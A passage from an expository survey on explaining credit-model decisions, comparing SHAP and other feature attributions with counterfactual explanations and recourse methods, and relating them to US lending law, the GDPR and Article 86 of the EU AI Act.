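A worst case might be rare in practice, so they also look at averages over a family of simple models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. They report that if xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1 over the baseline, the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. This is true when the baseline values also average zero, but not for every baseline that meets their condition. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, the signs differ only about 2 percent of the time.

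### Tests on trained models

Their experiments used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and picked 20 test cases. They shifted one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in each direction to see which direction raised the output. Then they checked whether the feature's score predicted that direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing on almost every dataset. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

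This failure comes partly from the experiment's assumption that a high score means raising the feature raises the output. With an average baseline, a helpful feature can score negative because the person is below average on it, as income did for the refused applicant. This may be why Integrated Gradients generally did better with every feature's minimum as the baseline, since nobody is below the minimum. The theorem does not depend on this assumption, but the experiments are weaker evidence than they seem about what a careful reader could learn from the scores.

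Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found similar results with human participants in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They asked people whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature rose, with 20 participants for each kind of explanation. Those who saw LIME scores were right 69.4 percent of the time, compared with 41.4 percent for SHAP and 48.6 percent for no explanation. The difference between SHAP and no explanation was not significant. The researchers also trained a machine learning model to answer the same questions. After 1,000 examples, it was right 99.7 percent of the time with LIME, 64.9 percent with SHAP and 60.3 percent with no explanation. Even a model trained on the right answers gained little from SHAP scores, so people misreading the scores is unlikely to be the whole problem.

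Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs until the answer is clear. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. If the output cannot change faster than some known rate, any noticeable effect must cover a region of inputs of some minimum size, so enough random changes to the watermark will find it. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect a 1 percent effect more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

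A loan applicant's question is usually much narrower, such as whether she would be approved with savings at 1.0 and income at 0.68. Running the model once on those values would answer it. The lender can easily do this, but the applicant normally cannot, because she has no access to the model. A counterfactual search automates the process by choosing which inputs to try.

### Why good advice sometimes has to jump

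Fokkema and colleagues proved a theorem that covers every attribution method, as well as counterfactuals. They treat an attribution as a direction in which to move and define two desirable properties. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever a person can reach a satisfactory outcome within their limits, the attribution points towards a reachable input with such an outcome. For anyone else, the attribution may be anything. A method is robust if its attributions vary continuously with the input, so that nearly identical people get nearly identical advice. For any limit on how far people can move, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties.

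The proof idea uses the model f(x) = x². Suppose that approval requires an output of at least 1 and that people can change x by up to 1.2. The model refuses everyone between −1 and 1, and each can get approved by reaching −1 or 1.

| Position of the person | Can reach −1 | Can reach 1 | Advice must point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and −0.2 | yes | no | left |
| Between −0.2 and 0.2 | yes | yes | left or right |
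| Between 0.2 and 1 | no | yes | right |

The attribution has to be negative at −0.5 and positive at 0.5, so a continuous attribution would equal zero somewhere in between. Zero is never acceptable advice here, because it gives the applicant no direction to move even though everyone in this range can get approved, so the attribution must jump. SmoothGrad's score is 2x, which is continuous and gives an applicant at 0 no advice. The nearest counterfactual has the required jump, from −1 to 1, as the applicant's position passes 0.

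The conflict depends on how far people can move. If the limit were 0.8 instead of 1.2, nobody between −0.2 and 0.2 could reach approval. The attribution could then be zero in that range, so it could change sign smoothly.

Fokkema and colleagues give a realistic example of a rule that approves both extremes, inspired by one author's struggle to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card. Their model squares the difference in average brightness between the person and the background, and rejects the photo if the result is too small. Making the background either darker or lighter can fix a rejected photo. For one rejected photo, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave every pixel a score of zero. LIME gave every pixel the same large positive score when the researchers marked out the person and the background by hand. SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative score. Brightening or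 darkening the whole photo evenly doesn't change the contrast, so none of these scores would have helped the applicant.

The applicant's lender avoids the conflict because its formula is linear. More generally, the nearest approved profile gives advice with both properties if the approved profiles form a convex set, meaning any mixture of two approved profiles would also be approved. Adding a squared feature to the formula can make the set non-convex.

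Fokkema and colleagues discuss several ways out:

- Accept the jumps. For counterfactuals in simple approve-or-refuse problems, they occur only where two approved profiles are equally near. Such points are rare, but many people may be close to one.
- Use only very simple models, which they consider too restrictive.
- Explain the decision in terms of other features. The photo model could ask for more contrast and leave the user to decide how to get it.
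- Return a set of directions. In the x² example, the answer would be "left" at −0.5, "left or right" at 0 and "right" at 0.5.

The last option is the most useful for deciding whether to give people several explanations. The set of directions still changes suddenly at −0.2, where "right" is added, but two people with almost the same x always have at least one direction in common. This option requires several counterfactuals, and adding an attribution to a single counterfactual would not achieve the same thing.

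If a choice is necessary, Fokkema and colleagues put recourse before robustness. This seems right because, in the x² example, two people on either side of the jump get opposite advice, but the advice works for both.

### How often the highlighted features can help

The two theorems show that failures are possible, but not how often they affect borrowers. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured this for the kind of list that American lenders often send to refused applicants, made up of the features with the largest SHAP or LIME scores. They also proposed a replacement, the responsiveness score, which is the share of possible changes to one feature that would lead to approval. The calculation has four steps:

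1. Write down how each feature can change. For example, age cannot change at will, and a longer account history also makes the person older.
2. List every profile that the person could reach by changing one feature, including any knock-on effects. If there are too many to list, take a random sample.
3. Run the model on each of these profiles.
4. Divide the number of approvals by the number of profiles.

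In one example, the model refuses a 24-year-old applicant with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always work, so it scores 1, while age scores 0.

Suppose the refused applicant's income can rise to at most 1.0. Approval starts at 0.88, so 30 percent of the possible increases from 0.60 would succeed, and income has a responsiveness score of 0.30. Credit history scores 0 if she cannot change it. Savings also score 0, because no increase in savings alone is enough. The responsiveness score therefore misses the combination of savings and income, just as SHAP did. The score also depends on how far each feature can change. If income could rise to 2.0, it would score 0.80, although getting to 0.88 would be no easier for her.

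Cheon and colleagues trained three kinds of model on each of three lending datasets: HELOC (5,842 applications for credit secured on a home), German Credit (1,000 applicants), and Give Me Some Credit (120,268 borrowers). For each refusal, they listed the four features with the highest scores. They also tested "action-aware" versions of SHAP and LIME, which drop the features that nobody can change. For logistic regression, the table gives the percentage of lists in which no feature could reverse the refusal on its own. The last column gives the lowest possible percentage, which is above zero because some people need to change several features and others cannot get approved at all.

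| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Action-aware LIME | Action-aware SHAP | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 92.7 | 77.3 | 76.8 | 70.3 | 59.0 |
| German Credit | 91.7 | 100.0 | 59.4 | 65.1 | 25.8 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 65.5 | 46.8 | 56.0 | 33.1 | 27.6 |

The last column matters for judging SHAP. On HELOC, only 41.0 percent of refused applicants could get approved by changing a single feature. SHAP listed such a feature for just over half of them, and its action-aware version did so for 72 percent. On Give Me Some Credit, SHAP did so for 73 percent and the action-aware version for 92 percent, so filtering out unchangeable features solves much of the problem on that dataset. On German Credit, however, SHAP listed such a feature for nobody, and the action-aware version did so for fewer than half of the applicants who had a single-feature option.

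The assumptions about what people can change are also most debatable for German Credit. Cheon and colleagues call their constraints indisputable, yet they treat 27 of the 36 features as unchangeable, including the size and length of the loan. An applicant can often ask for a smaller loan, and although that is arguably a different request, many borrowers would still like to know that it would succeed.

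Lists made with responsiveness scores contain only features that can reverse the refusal on their own, but this is true by construction. They also don't show how much to change a feature or in which direction. In another test, Cheon and colleagues kept the exact values in Give Me Some Credit instead of sorting them into ranges. One applicant was using 99 percent of her available credit, and XGBoost would have approved her at 66 percent but not at 55 percent. Another had a monthly income of 4,100 and could get approved only by earning at least 581 less. Fewer than 7 percent of the SHAP and LIME lists included a feature that could reverse the refusal on its own when changed in the expected direction by any amount beyond some threshold.

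These last cases reflect faults in the model as much as in the explanation. Advising someone to earn less would be accurate for such a model, but the lender would do better to correct it.

### Refusals that nobody can reverse

Some refused applicants have a fixed prediction, meaning that nothing they can do would change it. No choice of features can give them useful advice, but SHAP and LIME still produce a list of features for them. Cheon and colleagues counted these applicants in each dataset, and the table shows them as a percentage of everyone refused.

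| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 22.2 | 31.3 | 53.1 |
| German Credit | 7.4 | 28.6 | 11.8 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6 | 0.2 | 11.5 |

Fixed predictions can arise even when a model fits its data as well as possible. In an example from the same paper, a lender knows only whether applicants are at least 60 and whether they have savings of at least 60,000. In its records, most of the older applicants failed to repay, whether or not they had the savings. The most accurate model therefore refuses all older applicants, and they cannot change that by saving more.

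On HELOC, the three models predicted repayment almost equally well on new cases, but the share of refused applicants with fixed predictions was more than twice as large under XGBoost as under logistic regression. A lender could help many of these people by switching models, but no explanation could help them.

Finding fixed predictions requires checking combinations of changes, because a person for whom no single feature works may still succeed by changing two. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) introduced a way to do this by listing every profile that a person can reach and running the model on all of them. The list is often too long, or infinite if features are continuous. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, therefore draw a random sample of reachable profiles. If none of them gets approved, the lender can conclude with confidence 1 − α that less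 than a share τ of all reachable profiles would succeed, provided that the sample is larger than

log α / log(1 − τ)

This means 299 profiles for 95 percent confidence and a share of 1 percent. Dropping one constraint at a time in this method can also show which one is blocking approval.

If the refused applicant can raise her income and savings to 1.0 but cannot change her credit history, 55 percent of the profiles she can reach would be approved, so her refusal is not fixed. But a sample with no approvals would not prove that a refusal is fixed, since it might have missed a rare combination that would be approved.

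Checking applicants one by one can also miss people who have not applied yet. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) searches for regions of possible applicants whose predictions are all fixed, and reports that checks on individual cases do not reliably detect these regions.

All these methods need someone to specify what people can change, and this varies from person to person. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) separates what a person can change from what they would find easier to change. A higher income may be possible in general but out of reach for someone caring for a relative. A refusal that is fixed under very loose constraints stays fixed under tighter ones, so a lender can rely on that finding, but the lender cannot promise that everyone else has a way to get approved.

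### The defence of attributions

Defenders of attributions can reply that attributions were never meant to give advice. When Sudjianto and Burakov compare refused applicants with people who narrowly passed, the Shapley contributions add up exactly to the difference in score, so they fully account for the chosen comparison. Whether the applicant can close that gap is a separate question. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) similarly uses attributions to audit models and convey the main drivers of risk, and a separate search to recommend changes.

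An applicant may benefit from knowing that a feature counted against her even if she cannot change it. If the lender wrongly recorded a missed payment, an attribution that ranks payment history first could help her find the error. If her age counted against her, she might have grounds for a complaint. An action-aware list would leave out both features.

Attributions and advice can also overlap. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) compares them for one policyholder of a property insurer. Basement type had the largest SHAP and LIME scores, and three of the four recommended sets of changes included it. But the policyholder could not change six of the ten features on each list or, in the case of the cause of damage, could not know it in advance. The SHAP scores of the other four totaled only about −0.002, while the recommended changes would have lowered the predicted loss ratio from 0.40 to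 between 0.17 and 0.34. SHAP compared the building's prediction with the average prediction instead of with the prediction for an altered version of the same building.

Explanations written in words can also give a true reason for a refusal without giving useful advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied explanations that language models wrote for refusals under fixed rules. In one case, a family was refused public housing because it had too many assets and because it owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. The explanation truthfully mentioned the assets but left out the home, so a family that reduced its assets and applied again would be refused again. Advice has to include at least one feature from every separate reason for the refusal. Across 20 language models, when a refusal had several reasons, whether an explanation gave a true one predicted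 no better than chance whether acting on it could work. The strongest models gave workable explanations for 92 to 99 percent of these refusals, so the problem is less the use of words than stopping at the first correct reason.

The defence works for questions about how an output differs from a baseline, but auditors often want to know whether a model responds to a feature at all. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues also applies to that question. An applicant who suspects that her age counted against her would learn more if the lender reran the model with only her age changed. Even that test would miss any effect of age through related features, such as the length of her credit history.

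## What counterfactuals leave out and what the law asks for

A counterfactual search returns a profile the model would approve, so it avoids the main fault of feature scores as advice. For the refused applicant, the search returned an income of 0.88. A credit history of 0.67 would also have been enough, as would many combinations of higher income, longer history and larger savings. Someone has to choose which of these she sees, and the lender often does so just by picking a distance measure.

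### Who decides which change is smallest

Lenders usually scale features by how much they vary in the training data, which may have little to do with how hard the features are to change. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, imagine one lender whose data make another year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and a competitor whose data make it equivalent to $10,000. If both would approve a man once he either earned $7,000 more or stayed in his job for another year, the first lender would recommend the extra year and the second would recommend the extra income.

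Barocas and his co-authors would rather measure how much money, effort or time a change takes, but this varies from person to person. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 online workers 20 refused loan applications, each with two counterfactuals, and asked which they found more acceptable. The workers chose the nearer one in 63.81 percent of cases, where guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers kept only pairs in which the nearer counterfactual was the harder one by their own estimate of how difficult each feature is to change, so these pairs were not typical. The workers often disagreed with that estimate and with each other. One would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than borrowed less. In a follow-up with 41 people, a model that used each person's difficulty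 weights and the largest changes they would accept predicted their choices 84.37 percent of the time.

Most lenders set an interest rate as well as approving or refusing loans, so the lender also has to choose a target rate for the counterfactual. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could choose the rate that earns it the most. A borrower who wants only a cheap loan could follow the advice and then qualify for an expensive one.

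### Reasons missing from a counterfactual

The refused applicant cannot tell from the figure of 0.88 that her credit history accounts for most of her shortfall against the average applicant. Counterfactuals chosen for recourse favor features that are easy to change, so they tend to omit those she cannot change. If race or gender weighed heavily in the decision, she might wrongly conclude that the outcome had been under her control.

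*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what a counterfactual explanation can leave out. A lender tells a woman that it would have approved her if her income had been above $3,000, her job tenure ten years longer and her loan $100,000 smaller. Being a man would also have been enough, but the lender deliberately leaves this out.

Her counterfactual also cannot show her how much other people have to change. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* gives the example of two otherwise comparable applicants, one who needs $200 more income and one who needs $400 more. Both could receive accurate counterfactuals without learning of the difference. In the paper's mortgage data, refused women were further from approval than refused men, even when the model met standard criteria for treating the two groups equally.

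### What has to stay the same

A counterfactual lists the features to change, on the assumption that the others stay the same. Nearly all existing search methods return what Amgoud and Cooper call credulous reasons, which are not guaranteed to hold if any other feature changes.

One action often changes several features. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that looks at income and length of employment, and an applicant who learns that she should earn more but may not know that length of employment also counts. If she finds a better-paid job, her length of employment drops to zero, and the lender may refuse her again. If she waits for a raise in her present job, her length of employment grows, so a smaller raise than the lender mentioned might be enough.

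The refused applicant could have the same problem. Suppose she reached an income of 0.88 by taking a job abroad, and the move reduced her credit history from 0.2 to 0. Her score would be 0.54, still below the 0.6 she needs, and only an income of 1.0 would make up for the loss. She could at least have learned from her SHAP scores against the average applicant that credit history matters, but they would have given her no reason to avoid spending her savings, which scored zero.

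Even a person who changes only the right feature can still be refused. A model might score people who have spent two to four years in their job higher than those who have spent five or more, so someone advised to wait could wait too long. The lender may also retrain the model before the person applies again. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and her co-authors wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour even if its model has changed. This would deal with retraining, but not with side effects on other features.

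### Actions and their consequences

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, account for side effects with a causal model, a set of equations that describes how some features depend on others. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance comes to at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. A counterfactual search could produce a recommendation to raise her salary to $100,000 or her balance to $30,000.

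Now suppose that people like her save 30 percent of their salary. A raise would then increase her balance too, and the lender can predict the result in three steps:

1. Work out what is particular to her. Thirty percent of her salary is $22,500, so the other $2,500 of her balance must come from elsewhere.
2. Set her salary to a new value, such as $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. Her balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

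Her total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000. A raise of $10,000 is enough, although the counterfactual asked for $25,000.

The advice can also fail because of side effects. Karimi et al. describe a farming team that wants a higher rice yield and learns that its paddy should be at a higher altitude. Moving uphill also lowers the temperature, by about 1°C per 100 metres, so the yield might not improve.

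They prove that acting on a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the profile it describes only if the changed features don't affect any others. Otherwise the person generally ends up with a different profile, which the model may or may not approve. They propose searching over actions instead of profiles, predicting the consequences of each action, and recommending the easiest one that leads to approval.

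This approach also separates features a person can change directly from those that change only as a result of something else. Nobody can set their own credit score, for example, but it may rise when they save more. A method that treats the credit score as fixed would miss this way to get approved.

Karimi and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice for 50 people whom a model had rated as bad risks on the German Credit data. Following the counterfactuals took on average 39 percent more effort than following their own method's advice when the model was a logistic regression, and 65 percent more when it was a decision tree. They had already proved that, if the causal model is correct, the action requiring the least effort never takes more effort than the counterfactual's, so only the size of the difference is informative. That size depends on causal equations they estimated from the data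 and on how they measured effort. For one 32-year-old man, the counterfactual was to wait six years, while their method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less. They counted this as 42 percent less effort, which again requires an exchange rate between years and dollars.

The main obstacle is that lenders rarely know the true causal model. Karimi and colleagues accept this, but reply that people who ignore causes also make a causal assumption, namely that features are independent or can be held fixed without effort. They are right, but a lender that adopts their method has to choose a causal model, which gives it another way to influence the advice.

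### Selecting a convenient counterfactual

A lender may also choose a counterfactual in order to mislead, a problem that Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) study in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. They consider all the explanations that the lender's models and methods can produce for one case and rank them by a criterion, such as changing the fewest features, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. They define an explanation as cherry-picked if it is not at the top of this ranking.

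They illustrate this with a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. The table shows five changed profiles that the model would approve. The distance in the last column uses income and age scaled to run from 0 to 1, and counts a change of gender or employment type as 1.

| Profile | Income | Gender | Employment | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
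| A | €28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.04 |
| B | €30,000 | female | permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.50 |
| C | €26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.02 |
| D | €35,000 | male | temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.47 |
| E | €30,000 | male | permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.80 |

A lender that has promised to show the profile with the fewest changed features must show A, which reveals that gender played a part. If it shows C instead, it is cherry-picking. But a lender that looks at the list before announcing its criterion can say that it always chooses the smallest distance, which puts C first. Because both criteria are standard, the definition is useful only if the lender must commit to one before seeing the results.

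Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could catch a provider who hides every counterfactual that changes a person's sex, relationship or marital status. They used the Adult-Income data, a random forest, and a version of DiCE that swaps in random values from other people's records until the decision changes. The auditor's ability to detect the omissions depended on what the provider disclosed.

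An auditor with full access has the code, the model, the random seeds and the stated criterion, and can rerun everything. The provider in this test generated ten counterfactuals per person. When he claimed to choose by distance, the auditor needed only ten people's explanations to see that he had sometimes passed over a nearer counterfactual. The same ten people's explanations showed no violation when he claimed to choose by the number of changed features, because his choices tied with the best available. Among the first 100 people, 8 had an explanation that showed he had broken the criterion. Even with full access, an auditor cannot prove that a provider is honest, because the provider may have tried other seeds or methods without disclosing them.

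With partial access, some of this information, such as the random seeds, is missing. Hinns and colleagues varied the seeds 100 times, with and without the ban on sensitive features, and averaged the number of changed features over the same 500 people. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the run with the ban changed fewer features, so the provider who was hiding something looked better. This can happen because the search stops at the first success, and a ban sometimes keeps it from making pointless changes. Switching to another version of DiCE made more difference than changing the seeds.

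An auditor who sees only the explanations can establish almost nothing, because some combination of model and method could have produced any of them. The auditor can establish more if the provider claims to use a simple model. Suppose the explanations imply that men need an income above €50,000 and women need one below it. No linear model behaves like this, so the provider must have misdescribed either the model or the method.

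These tests look for cherry-picking in standard measures of explanation quality, which is an indirect way to find a hidden dependence on sex. An auditor who can run the model could instead change only a person's sex and see whether the decision changes. This could reveal the dependence that the provider was hiding, but it would not prove that the provider had selected its explanations, and it would miss cases like profile A, where income has to change too.

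Hinns and colleagues recommend prevention over detection. They want providers to disclose their seeds, settings and computing budgets, and regulators to agree on standard criteria for each sector, so that a bank has fewer choices to exploit.

### Whether more explanations leave less to choose

Wachter and colleagues thought a varied set of counterfactuals would often be more informative than the single nearest one. A set also lets the applicant use what she knows about her own life, which the lender would otherwise have to guess or pry into. Whether it makes selective disclosure harder depends on who picks the set. Only two of the five profiles in the table, B and C, leave gender unchanged. A lender that has to show two explanations can choose those and hide the role of gender, but if it has to show three, at least one will include a change of gender.

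Adding an attribution may not solve the problem either. If the model uses gender directly, SHAP will normally give gender a nonzero score when the baseline includes both men and women. But the lender could choose a baseline containing only women, which would give gender a score of zero for every female applicant.

Requiring several explanations therefore leaves the lender less freedom if it has to fix the methods, the baseline and the number of explanations in advance. If it can choose them after seeing the results, each additional method gives it more options. A rule that required two kinds of explanation without fixing these choices in advance would do little to stop a lender that wanted to hide something.

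More disclosure also carries a risk for lenders. Barocas and colleagues point out that varied counterfactuals, or tools that let people try out changes, could reveal enough for someone to reconstruct the model. For a simple model, three exact counterfactuals can be enough. For the refused applicant, these are the profile with an income of 0.88, the one with a credit history of 0.67, and the nearest approved profile when all features can move. Anyone who knew the formula was linear could use them to work out the relative weights of all three features and the threshold. Reconstructing a complex model would take far more information, but Barocas and colleagues expect firms that worry about trade secrets or gaming to resist disclosure. At a minimum, they want lenders to disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest considering a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like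 the one lawyers owe their clients.

### Principal reasons in American credit law

American law has required lenders to explain refusals for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant all the principal reasons for the decision, though in practice lenders list no more than four. The reasons must be specific and must be the ones the lender actually used. Telling the applicant that she missed the qualifying score is not enough. Because these duties come from the Act and the regulation, they apply to lenders that use complex models regardless of which guidance on algorithms the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau keeps in force.

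Neither the Act nor the regulation defines a principal reason precisely. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which Barocas and colleagues quote, suggests two ways to find one. In both, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. That average can be taken over people who scored at or just above the passing mark, or over all applicants. For a linear scorecard, both methods are the SHAP calculation with different baselines.

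The two methods can rank the refused applicant's features differently. Her credit history scored −0.18 and her income −0.05 against the average applicant. Suppose people who narrowly passed had an average income of 0.8, a credit history of 0.3 and savings of 0.6. Her income would score −0.10 against them, her credit history −0.03 and her savings −0.02. The official interpretation allows either ranking, although a letter with room for four reasons could mention both income and credit history.

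The law therefore requires an attribution. The lender does not have to tell her what would have been enough, or even whether a feature's value was too high or too low. It may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. A counterfactual would be more useful to her, but on its own it could fail to meet the legal requirement. If the lender wrote only that she needed an income of 0.88, it would leave out her credit history, which is the main reason according to one of the two suggested methods.

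Barocas and colleagues relate this to two ideas of what respecting an applicant's autonomy requires. Principal reasons justify the decision to her, since she deserves to know what counted against her, while a counterfactual helps her act. Congress seems to have wanted some of both, because the Act's legislative history refers to applicants learning "where and how their credit status is deficient".

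### Automated decisions under European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Wachter and her co-authors proposed counterfactuals in 2017 partly to satisfy this regulation, but lawyers disagreed for years about what it required. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union.

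The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and said trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. Equal weights, like the gradient of the lender's formula, are the same for every customer, so she could not tell from them which of her details had lowered her score.

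The GDPR still covered the case, even though the agency had produced only a score and the operator had made the decision. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court's 2023 ruling on the German agency SCHUFA had treated automated scoring as itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when dealing with the person.

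An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that the agency had to give the woman her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted it to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check its accuracy. In a passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the Court of Justice instead held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It said that a complex formula was not sufficient, but that a national court could accept an explanation of how far the result would have changed with different personal data.

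The last suggestion closely resembles a counterfactual, but the Court offered it as one acceptable way to make an explanation intelligible, and did not require the nearest counterfactual or advice that the person could act on. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand the decision and challenge it. To challenge it, she needs to know which data the agency used and how they affected her score, even if she cannot change any of them. A counterfactual that mentions only her income would not tell her that the agency had also used her address. Of the three legal duties, this one is the strongest reason to combine an attribution with counterfactuals, although the Court did not put it in those terms.

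The judgment also limits what companies can withhold. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that if a company thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must inform an authority or a court, which then balances the interests at stake. A regulator could therefore see more of a model than the applicant does, which would help with the kind of audit Hinns and colleagues describe.

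The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, after separate amendments to the AI Act had become law.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people seriously affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The person can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision". The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it matters most when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a model, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not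 cover that case.

It is less clear when a refused applicant can first rely on it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and kept 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, except for provisions with their own dates. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems under Annex III.

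Article 86 is in the part of the Act on remedies, outside the chapter that sets requirements for high-risk systems, which suggests that it applies from August 2026. But the right covers only decisions based on Annex III systems, and a lender could argue that no system counts as one until the postponed rules apply, so the right would have no practical effect before December 2027.

Neither an attribution nor a counterfactual can describe the system's role in the procedure. The lender would have to explain, for example, whether the loan officer could overrule the score and whether she looked at anything else. The "main elements of the decision" are closer to an attribution, because they concern what the decision was based on. If the officer weighed other evidence, SHAP scores for the model would cover only part of the basis for her decision, and a counterfactual for the model might not predict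 what she would decide next time.

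## Methods that combine attributions and counterfactuals

A lender has several ways to tell the refused applicant both why it refused her and how she could get approved, and each leaves out something different. It can merge the attribution and counterfactual calculations into one, score the changes in a counterfactual it has already found, or show her an attribution and a counterfactual side by side.

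### Counterfactuals as the baseline for SHAP

SHAP compares a case with whatever population the user supplies, so the simplest way to merge the two families is to supply counterfactuals. Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, developed this idea at the bank J.P. Morgan and called it counterfactual SHAP. It has four steps:

1. Find a set of counterfactuals for the person. In the experiments, these were the 100 most similar cases in the training data that received the other decision.
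2. Calculate Shapley scores against each counterfactual separately.
3. Average the scores.
4. For each feature, check whether the average value in the set is above or below the person's own, and report that direction along with the score.

The last step supplies the direction of change, which Shapley scores alone do not give.

Suppose the search returns two approved profiles for the refused applicant. One raises only her income, to 0.88, and the other raises her income to 0.68 and her savings to 1.0. The profiles average 0.78 for income, 0.2 for credit history and 0.75 for savings. Her income scores 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.78) = −0.09, her savings score 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.75) = −0.05, and her credit history scores 0. The scores add up to −0.14, which is exactly how far she fell short of approval. Her savings scored zero against the average applicant and zero for responsiveness, but they have a nonzero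 score here because one of the profiles raises them.

| Compared with | Income | Credit history | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | −0.05 | −0.18 | 0 | −0.23 |
| Profile A: income 0.88 | −0.14 | 0 | 0 | −0.14 |
| Profile B: income 0.68, savings 1.0 | −0.04 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| A and B | −0.09 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.14 |
| A, B and a profile with credit history 0.67 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.14 |

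Counterfactual SHAP shows how she differs from similar people whom the model would approve. The result depends on who is in the comparison set. Adding a profile with a longer credit history makes credit history almost as important as income. A lender that searches only for changes she can make will never report credit history as a reason. Averaging also hides the individual profiles, so she cannot tell from the attributions of −0.09 and −0.05 that an income of 0.88 would be enough without extra savings.

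With a linear model, she could safely aim for the average of the two profiles, which scores exactly 0.6. Aiming for the average isn't always safe with a curved model. In the x² example from the theorem on recourse, a person at 0 has two equally near counterfactuals, −1 and 1, whose average is 0. Counterfactual SHAP gives x a score of −1 but no direction to move in, although moving far enough either way would work.

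Albini and colleagues tested the method on simulated people. Each person changed only the top-scoring features that counted against them, in the reported directions, until the model's decision changed. The researchers measured the size of the change by how many percentiles the features had to move. On two credit datasets and one about wine quality, with up to 4,000 unfavourable decisions from each, counterfactual SHAP led to the smaller change more often than SHAP with any of three ordinary baselines. The comparison was slightly uneven because ordinary SHAP doesn't give directions. The researchers gave it one fixed direction per feature, based on the feature's correlation with the outcome across the whole dataset. Counterfactual SHAP had directions for each person, so some of its advantage may come from those rather than from its baseline.

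The method is fast if the counterfactuals can be found quickly. With tree-based models and nearest neighbours, an explanation took 0.6 to 2.6 milliseconds, about the same as ordinary SHAP. A slower counterfactual search would add to that time.

### When counting changes gives the same scores

Mothilal and colleagues had turned counterfactuals into attributions in another way, by counting how often each feature changes. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, proved that counting and counterfactual SHAP give identical scores under three conditions:

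- SHAP explains the decision, coded as 0 or 1, instead of the model's score.
- Each counterfactual has one unit of credit, which the count divides equally among the features it changes.
- Each counterfactual is maximally sparse, meaning that undoing any of its changes, alone or together, brings back the original decision.

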